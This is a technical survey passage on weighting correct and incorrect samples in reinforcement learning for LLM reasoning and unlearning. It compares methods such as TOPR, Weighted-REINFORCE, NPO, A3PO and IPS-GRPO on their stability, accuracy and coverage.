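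Arnal and colleagues also analyze repeated rounds, in which each round's result supplies the samples for the next. As long as the baseline stays below the average reward, no round lowers the expected reward. Reaching the best possible reward may require an even lower baseline, but a very low one slows learning. At or above the average reward, the guarantee no longer holds, and the first round usually leaves only one response, so later rounds cannot improve the result.

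The first test was a choice among 100 options with random rewards, where the old samples had an average reward of about 0.54. Training kept many options when the baseline was just below that average, but only one when it was at or above it. After 40 rounds, baselines of 0.525 and 0.54 gave worse results than baselines of 0.5 or less, and with baselines above the average, training got stuck on a suboptimal option.

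They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with rewards of +1 and −1, taking new samples from the model only every 250 steps. The baseline was each group's average reward plus a shift between −0.5 and +0.3. Training accuracy improved as the shift rose toward zero, and test accuracy showed the same trend more weakly. At shifts of zero or above, both accuracies collapsed, sooner for larger shifts, and entropy fell. In a repeat with seven runs per setting, every run with a shift of zero collapsed, while a shift of −0.1 made training more stable. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct showed the same pattern.

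NSR lies well beyond the range they tested. With the same rewards and 50% accuracy, it corresponds to a shift of +1. But the samples in ordinary RLVR are much fresher, and clipping limits how far each batch can move the model. The loss of entropy also differs from the garbled text that Tang and colleagues saw, so the theorem doesn't explain every kind of breakdown.

This threshold may help explain why Weighted-REINFORCE lasts longer than NSR. On a scale where rewards are 1 and 0, Weighted-REINFORCE has a baseline of about 0.91 and NSR has a baseline of 1. Weighted-REINFORCE is therefore on the stable side of the threshold for prompts that the model solves more than 91% of the time, while NSR is never on the stable side. Such prompts become more common as training succeeds.

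Lowering the baseline by $\delta$ adds $\delta\log\pi(y)$ to the objective for every sampled response, correct or not. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) therefore describes AsymRE as REINFORCE plus a term for imitating the older model. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) reaches the same conclusion and argues that the extra term keeps the model close to responses the data covers.

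*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently tested AsymRE on off-policy data and found that it averaged 48.4% on seven mathematics benchmarks, compared with 46.4% for GRPO. AsymRE scored 9 points higher than GRPO on MATH500 but lower on AMC23, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

### Tapering the penalties

Le Roux and colleagues keep the penalties but make them fade. Their method, TOPR, uses rewards of +1 and −1 and follows the gradient

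$$\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\mu(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\;-\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\mu(y)\,\min\!\left\{\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)},\,1\right\}\nabla\log\pi(y)$$

Correct responses always have full weight, so the model can quickly learn a good response that it currently considers unlikely. An incorrect response loses weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it. On-policy sampling limits penalties in a similar way, because the model rarely samples unlikely responses. The weight is a ratio of probabilities for the whole response, so it can fall quickly. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% less likely, the penalty drops to 0.7% of its original weight. Le Roux and colleagues prove that the objective has an upper bound if the weight on incorrect responses can fall to zero, but has none if that weight has a positive minimum.

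The TOPR (Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE) experiments trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on stored samples of its own output, 16 per training question for GSM8K and 32 for MATH, without a KL penalty. On GSM8K, plain REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed into mostly invalid output. PPO made little progress, because most responses soon passed its clipping limits. DPO did better, but TOPR reached the highest accuracy. On MATH, TOPR nearly doubled the original model's pass@1.

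Training on only the correct responses was stable but produced a substantially less accurate model. TOPR's advantage came largely from GSM8K test questions that the model otherwise rarely or never solved, so the penalties appear to have improved coverage as well as average accuracy.

TOPR worked best when correct responses made up only 10 to 20% of the training signal, counting both their number and the weight that the baseline gave them. If half of the stored responses are correct, a 10% share requires a baseline of 0.8, far above the average reward of 0. Arnal and colleagues' advice to emphasize correct responses applies to AsymRE, whose penalties never fade. TOPR's penalties do fade, so it can use many more of them without collapsing.

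A method of choosing training data called Anna Karenina sampling takes advantage of this. For each problem, it draws 64 responses, keeps only the first correct one and fills the rest of the batch with randomly chosen incorrect ones. Over repeated rounds on GSM8K, it reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for uniform sampling. It helped less in the early rounds on MATH, where correct responses were scarce.

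### Unlearning

The same instability appears in unlearning, which tries to remove the influence of particular training texts, such as private information, without retraining the model from scratch. The simplest approach is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training on the unwanted text by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{forget set}}\bigl[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\bigr]$$

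Gradient ascent on stored examples is a pure penalty. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested it on TOFU, a benchmark of biographies of 200 fictitious authors. Forgetting improved briefly and then worsened, while performance on other tasks quickly dropped to zero and the model wrote gibberish. They call this catastrophic collapse and attribute it to the penalty not weakening on examples the model has already forgotten.

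Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), takes the DPO loss and removes the preferred response:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}=\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{forget set}}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

This loss can't fall below zero. If $\rho$ is the ratio inside it, the loss's gradient is that of gradient ascent multiplied by $2\rho^\beta/(1+\rho^\beta)$. The multiplier starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely, much like TOPR's weight on incorrect responses. When the text is 100 times less likely than at the start, the multiplier is about 0.02 with $\beta=1$ but 0.77 with $\beta=0.1$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

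With negative preference optimization (NPO), a model's drift towards collapse grows roughly logarithmically with the number of training steps, rather than linearly. On the TOFU unlearning benchmark, combining NPO with ordinary training on the text to be retained gave the first reasonable results for forgetting half of the data, while earlier methods struggled to forget a tenth. *CALIBURN* (2026) notes that researchers still often add such a retention term to protect general knowledge. In practice, therefore, NPO is often not a purely negative method.

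*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* reports that NPO remains a widely used baseline, but newer methods have improved on it. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes one of these, SimNPO, which drops the reference model and uses the average log-probability per token. Its penalty therefore depends on how likely the text is now, rather than on how far its probability has fallen.

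*Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) points out that a model can lower NPO's ratio by raising the logits of unrelated tokens, so a lower loss doesn't prove that the model has forgotten what it was meant to forget. In the paper's tests, NPO reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 58.5% to 43.7%. SimNPO reduced it to 49.5%, and RMU to 57.5%. RMU alters the model's internal representations instead of directly penalizing text.

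## Methods that weight the two signals differently

Training on correct answers alone reduces coverage, and training on incorrect answers alone can eventually break a model. Researchers have therefore tried combining the two with different weights. Some methods give all correct responses one weight and all incorrect responses another. Others vary the weight by token or problem, or change the reward itself.

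### Fixed weights

The simplest of these methods is Weighted-REINFORCE. Zhu and colleagues multiply the positive part of the loss by a constant $\lambda$ and leave the negative part alone:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{y\ \text{correct}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr]+\mathbb{E}_x\Bigl[\sum_{y\ \text{incorrect}}\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\Bigr]$$

They set $\lambda$ to 0.1, so a correct response counts a tenth as much as an incorrect one. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the method scored 76.6% on MATH at pass@1, level with PPO and about a point above NSR. At pass@256 it scored 96.7%, compared with 96.9% for both NSR and the base model. On AIME 2025 it scored 10.6% at pass@1 and 56.7% at pass@256, where it solved 17 of the 30 problems, one more than NSR. On AMC23 it solved 39 of the 40 problems at pass@256, one fewer than NSR. The small positive reward barely reduced coverage, but the gains over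 NSR were also small.

With exact gradients, $\lambda$ would change only the step size. Equal weights give an average update of $2\nabla P$, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 gives $1.1\nabla P$, in the same direction. When answers are sampled, $\lambda$ also changes the noise. In the earlier example, two correct answers have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3, and a wrong answer has 0.1. With a step size of 1, the change in log-odds between the correct answers has a standard deviation of 0.90 per draw under equal weights and 0.13 when $\lambda$ is 0.1. For the same average progress, the smaller $\lambda$ produces about a quarter of the noise.

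Weighted-REINFORCE has also done well in other groups' tests. Xu and colleagues compared training methods on two models and five benchmarks, and Weighted-REINFORCE had the second-best average pass@16, behind their own method, NOPO. NOPO came first in nine of the ten comparisons. It fell short on a set of olympiad problems where the verifier missed the largest share of wrong answers, which left fewer responses to penalize.

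Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the advantages of either the correct or the incorrect responses multiplied by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5, and left the other group unchanged. Larger positive weights raised the training reward faster but lowered entropy and shortened responses, and larger negative weights had the opposite effects. A positive weight half as large as the negative one gave the best validation results.

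The ratio of positive to negative weights mattered more than their absolute sizes. For example, doubling the positive advantages had much the same effect as halving the negative ones. This is probably because Tang and colleagues used AdamW, which divides each parameter's update by a running estimate of the size of its gradient, so multiplying every advantage by the same number changes little.

### Why the preferred ratios differ

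The ratios of 0.1 in Zhu and colleagues' method and 0.5 in Tang and colleagues' method are not directly comparable because they multiply different quantities. Zhu and colleagues weight raw rewards of +1 and −1, so the total positive push also depends on how many responses are correct. At an accuracy of $P$, the ratio of total positive push to total negative push is $0.1\,P/(1-P)$. This is 0.17 at 63% accuracy, the base model's score on MATH, and 0.33 at 77%, roughly where training ended. Tang and colleagues weight normalized advantages, whose positive and negative totals are equal in size within each group before weighting, so a weight of 0.5 makes the ratio of total pushes 0.5 at any accuracy. The two methods would have the same ratio of total pushes at 83% accuracy.

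A small positive weight also shrinks the update more when the advantages are normalized. With raw rewards, a positive weight of 0.1 gives an average update of $1.1\nabla P$ on every prompt. With normalized advantages and a large group, a positive weight of $w$ multiplies the usual update on a prompt by $w(1-P)+P$. If $w$ is 0.1, a prompt that the model solves one time in eight keeps only 21% of its usual update, while one it solves seven times in eight keeps 89%. The model then learns mostly from problems it can already do. If $w$ is 0.5, the two prompts keep 56% and 94%.

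The groups' different goals could explain the rest of the gap. Zhu and colleagues wanted good results over the whole range of $k$, and used 0.1 without comparing it with other values. Tang and colleagues chose the ratio that did best on their validation problems, and the lowest ratio they tested was 0.2. They also built on DAPO, which already preserves some variety, so they had less to gain from a heavy penalty.

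### A weight that follows entropy

The best ratio may also change during training. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EAPO*, keep the negative weight at 1 and tie the positive weight to the model's entropy:

$$w_t^+=\operatorname{clip}\!\left(w_0\,\frac{\mathcal H_t}{\mathcal H_0},\,0,\,2\right)$$

Here $\mathcal H_0$ is the entropy at the start of training, $\mathcal H_t$ is the current entropy and $w_0$ is normally 0.2. If entropy halves, the positive weight falls to 0.1, which slows further narrowing. If entropy doubles, the weight rises to 0.4, which pulls the model back towards answers that scored well.

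Zeng and colleagues tested the rule on Chinese-language medical questions with no single correct answer. They scored each response on its format, its similarity to a reference answer in wording and meaning, and another model's rating of its reasoning. A response counted as positive if it scored at least the average for its group of four. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on RJUA, a set of urology questions, and CMD, which covers five medical departments. Each figure averages the similarity scores for single responses and for the best of eight.

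| Method | RJUA | CMD |
|---|---|---|
| PSR | 0.635 | 0.457 |
| GRPO | 0.655 | 0.503 |
| NSR | 0.662 | 0.521 |
| Fixed positive weight of 0.05 | 0.627 | 0.517 |
| Fixed positive weight of 0.1 | 0.661 | 0.518 |
| Fixed positive weight of 0.2 | 0.672 | 0.508 |
| EAPO | 0.664 | 0.516 |

A different fixed setting beat EAPO on each dataset. Zeng and colleagues recommend a ratio of about 1 to 5, which holds for RJUA but not for CMD, where pure NSR did best. Most of these gaps are close to the noise. The paper lists equal weights twice for RJUA, once as GRPO and once in the sweep, and the two averages differ by 0.007.

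EAPO's better-supported advantage is that its results depend less on the starting weight. On RJUA, raising a fixed weight from 0.05 to 0.2 changed the score for similarity to the reference wording by 0.074, while the same increase in EAPO's starting weight changed it by at most 0.011. On CMD, the score varied by about the same amount for both methods. These scores don't measure coverage directly, because a good response can differ from the reference answer.

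### Weighting tokens instead of responses

Tang and colleagues' own method, A3PO, emphasizes the two groups of tokens that raised entropy in their tests. It multiplies the advantages of the least likely 20% of tokens in each correct response, and of the most likely 20% in each incorrect one, by

$$\max(2-0.005\,s,\ 1)$$

where $s$ is the training step. The multiplier starts at 2 and reaches 1 after 200 of the 300 steps. It fades because heavy penalties widen the mismatch between the sampling and training programs.

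The table shows average accuracy on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science questions and programming.

| Model | GRPO | DAPO | Weighted-REINFORCE | A3PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 35.0% | 36.3% | 37.4% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 42.5% | 44.1% | 45.3% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 58.9% | 60.1% | 60.9% | 63.4% |

Both halves of the rule contributed. On three mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 48.3% with neither half, 50.8% with either half alone and 53.2% with both. Keeping the multiplier at 2 throughout gave 51.8%. Tang and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on the five benchmarks used for evaluation, so the absolute scores are probably somewhat high. The scores are also averages over single responses, so they show that accuracy improved but not whether coverage did.

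*ResRL* addresses a different problem, that a penalty on a failed answer also falls on the steps it has in common with correct ones. Its argument starts from the model's last layer, which multiplies a vector $x$ representing the text so far by a matrix $W$ to get the logits. If $\delta$ is the gradient of a token's loss with respect to the logits, the gradient with respect to $W$ is $\delta x^\top$. For two tokens, the inner product of these gradients is therefore

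$$\langle\delta_1,\delta_2\rangle\,\langle x_1,x_2\rangle$$

Penalizing one token can strongly affect another only if both factors are large. ResRL uses the second factor to decide which penalties to weaken.

For each prompt, ResRL collects the internal vectors of up to 4,096 tokens from correct responses and finds the 64 directions along which they vary most. It then measures how much of the vector for each token in an incorrect response lies outside those directions. Tokens with a large remainder get the full penalty, and those with a small remainder get a reduced one. ResRL also multiplies positive advantages by 0.1, as Weighted-REINFORCE does.

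The baseline that the paper calls NSR is actually Weighted-REINFORCE. On six mathematics benchmarks, ResRL averaged 57.0% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 52.1% for that baseline and 53.1% for GRPO. The reported 9.4% improvement is relative, equal to 4.9 percentage points. The lead was 1.1 points with a 1.7B model and 2.8 points with an 8B model. On LiveCodeBench, ResRL raised pass@16 from 52.3% to 59.9%, so the benefit wasn't limited to single attempts.

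Because ResRL leaves out the first factor, it would weaken the penalty on the token where a failed answer first departs from a correct one. The text before that token is the same in both answers, so the two vectors are identical. Including the first factor would show that the penalty is harmless there, because lowering the wrong token's logit makes the right one more likely.

### Rewarding unlikely correct answers

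A weight that depends only on the verdict treats every correct answer alike. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, change the advantage according to how likely the response was:

$$A_i^{\text{DS}}=A_i+\begin{cases}-\gamma_p\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{if } y_i \text{ is correct}\\ +\gamma_n\log\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

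$\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the model that produced the sample. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so correct responses gain and incorrect ones lose, and both changes are larger for unlikely responses. With a $\gamma_p$ of 0.03, a correct response with a probability of $e^{-20}$ gains 0.6, and one with a probability of $e^{-30}$ gains 0.9. The change for correct responses acts much like an entropy bonus applied only to them, and the change for incorrect responses acts much like an entropy penalty applied only to them.

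Gai and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to two biases: correct answers that are already likely are sampled more often, and they then gain more probability. The first bias narrows the distribution, but the second doesn't, at least in the form they prove, where each correct answer gains probability in proportion to its base probability. This multiplies the probabilities of all correct answers by the same factor, so their ratios don't change, as in the filtered model.

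In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters trained on mathematics problems, differential smoothing raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points compared with GRPO. Another test compared both methods with the base model at up to 8,192 samples. GRPO fell behind the base model somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 samples and ended 3.8 points below it, while differential smoothing was still 1.6 points above the base model. In that test, differential smoothing outperformed GRPO at the low and high ends of the range, but GRPO was slightly better between 16 and 128 samples.

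They also tested when an ordinary entropy bonus helps, using 200 problems from each of four tasks. In one of these tasks, Countdown, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

| Task | Average number of correct solutions | Effect of entropy bonus on pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles about liars | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown with three numbers | 6.5 | +1.0% |
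| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

With only four tasks, the pattern could have other causes, but it makes sense that spreading probability out helps more when more of the alternatives are correct.

He and colleagues (2025) had already proposed a bonus for unlikely correct answers. Their method ranks the responses in a group by probability and rewards correct ones less the more probable they are. Using ranks limits how much a single very improbable response can gain. Gai and colleagues report that this method worked on some tasks but not on mathematics, and that differential smoothing beat it at every $k$ on MATH500 and Countdown. They attribute the difference to their extra term for incorrect answers.

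If the verifier can tell solutions apart, training can correct for how often each one appears. Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the share of the group that gave the same answer, a method they call IPS-GRPO. Suppose a group of $G$ responses contains $D$ different correct solutions. A solution that appears $n$ times then earns $G/n$ each time, and the average reward is exactly $D$. Its advantage, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, is

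$$\frac{G}{n}-D$$

A correct solution therefore gets a negative advantage if it makes up more than $1/D$ of the group. If a problem has only one correct answer and the verifier checks only that answer, every correct response earns the same reward. GRPO's normalization then cancels the change, making the method identical to GRPO.

The effects are large where solutions are easy to tell apart. Sinha and colleagues measured the share of valid answers a trained model could produce on HypoSpace, a set of puzzles with a known list of valid answers.

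| Puzzle type | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Logical rules for gene interactions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

The result for causal graphs depends heavily on the settings. The method puts a lower limit on the estimated share so that rare answers don't produce huge rewards. Across five group sizes and three limits, the score ranged from 17.6% to 43.9%, with no steady trend as groups grew. The main table reports the best of these fifteen results. In one drug-design task, IPS-GRPO found 1,580 unique molecules above a high reward threshold, compared with 418 for the established method REINVENT. The two methods use different training algorithms, so the new reward may not account for all of the gain.

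$\alpha$-DPG and MARA also change the reward to favour correct answers that would otherwise be rare.

### Training on pass@k

Another approach is to train directly on the quantity that measures coverage. If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, its chance of at least one success in $k$ tries is $1-(1-p)^k$, and the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta\bigl[1-(1-p)^k\bigr]=k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta p$$

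This is the ordinary gradient times a factor that depends on how hard the problem is. With $k=8$, the factor is about 7.5 at $p=0.01$, 3.8 at $p=0.1$ and 0.06 at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.9$ it is less than one millionth, so training practically stops reinforcing correct answers to problems that the model usually solves. Problems that the model solves less than about 26% of the time get more weight than in ordinary training, and the rest get less.

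The factor is small for easy problems because a correct response changes the outcome only if the other $k-1$ responses all fail. It applies equally to correct and incorrect responses, so pass@k training changes how much each problem counts but not the balance between the two signals.

It also does not favour rare solutions over common ones. With exact gradients and a single isolated problem, the factor changes how fast the probabilities move but not the path they follow. In the earlier example with two correct answers, the ratio between their probabilities would still be 2.2 when the error rate fell to 10%, but the model would take far longer to get there. Pass@k training therefore preserves variety mainly by stopping early on each problem, which lowers pass@1 accuracy.

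Gai and colleagues observed this trade-off. One pass@k method, with $k=4$, slightly raised Ministral-8B-Instruct's pass@64 on mathematics but lowered its pass@1. Training with the same method collapsed on Countdown. They attribute this to noisier gradients, because the method can give a correct solution no reward when the same group contains other correct ones.

### Doing without explicit penalties

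Other methods instead put more emphasis on correct answers. *UP* (2026) removes clipping for positive advantages but keeps it for negative ones, so an unlikely correct response can gain probability without hitting a limit, while penalties for incorrect responses stay bounded. TOPR combines full reinforcement with limited penalties for similar reasons.

*Improving Reasoning Ability via Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation under Positive Rollouts* (2026) drops the penalties altogether. Its method, POPO, trains only on correct responses, on the grounds that reinforcing them already lowers everything else. Its main theorem states that the update pushes down another response $y'$ whenever

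$$\pi_\theta(y'\mid x)>\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}-\mathcal H\right)$$

Adding an entropy bonus of strength $\beta$ to the softmax update gives the same condition. The bonus outweighs the downward push from reinforcement only for extremely unlikely responses. With a $\beta$ of 0.01, a response would have to be about $e^{100}$ times less likely than a typical one for this to happen.

POPO also keeps the model close to a slowly updated average of its own past parameters, which prevents sudden jumps. Because this average moves with the model, it can slow a gradual narrowing of the output distribution but doesn't stop it.

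The argument is sound for accuracy, since PSR and NSR have the same average update. It doesn't settle the question of coverage, because the implicit penalty falls on unsampled correct answers as well as wrong ones. An explicit penalty is at least applied to an answer the verifier has rejected.

### The methods on one group of responses

Suppose a group of eight responses contains a common correct solution five times, a rare correct solution once and two wrong answers. The table shows the advantage each method would give each response. The values for differential smoothing use assumed log-probabilities of −20, −30 and −25, respectively, and a $\gamma_n$ of 0.01.

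| Method | What it changes | Common correct | Rare correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | – | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE | Sign weights | +0.10 | +0.10 | −1.00 |
| Tang and colleagues' best ratio | Sign weights | +0.29 | +0.29 | −1.73 |
| EAPO, at the start | Sign weights | +0.12 | +0.12 | −1.73 |
| A3PO, at the start | Token weights | +0.58, doubled on unlikely tokens | +0.58, doubled on unlikely tokens | −1.73, doubled on likely tokens |
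| ResRL | Sign and token weights | +0.06 | +0.06 | −1.73, less on tokens that resemble correct ones |
| Pass@8 training | Problem weights | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Differential smoothing | Reward | +1.18 | +1.48 | −1.98 |
| He and colleagues' rank bonus | Reward | Smaller gain | Larger gain | Loss |
| IPS-GRPO | Reward | −0.17 | +2.54 | −0.85 |
| POPO | Sign weights | Gain | Gain | No direct update |

Only the methods that change the reward give the rare solution a larger advantage than the common one. The other methods can protect the rare solution only indirectly, for example by reinforcing the common one less. Of the three reward methods, IPS-GRPO distinguishes rare from common solutions most sharply, but it needs a verifier that can identify solutions. Differential smoothing needs only the response's probability, so, like MARA, it also rewards unusual wording and greater length.

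A3PO and differential smoothing both give extra weight to what is unlikely in a correct answer, but they treat wrong answers differently. A3PO increases the penalty on likely tokens, which raises entropy, while differential smoothing increases the penalty on unlikely responses, which lowers it. A3PO also conflicts with ResRL, because the likely tokens in wrong answers often belong to ordinary steps that correct answers contain too. All three methods improved on their baselines, but the baselines differed, and nobody has yet compared the three in the same training setup.
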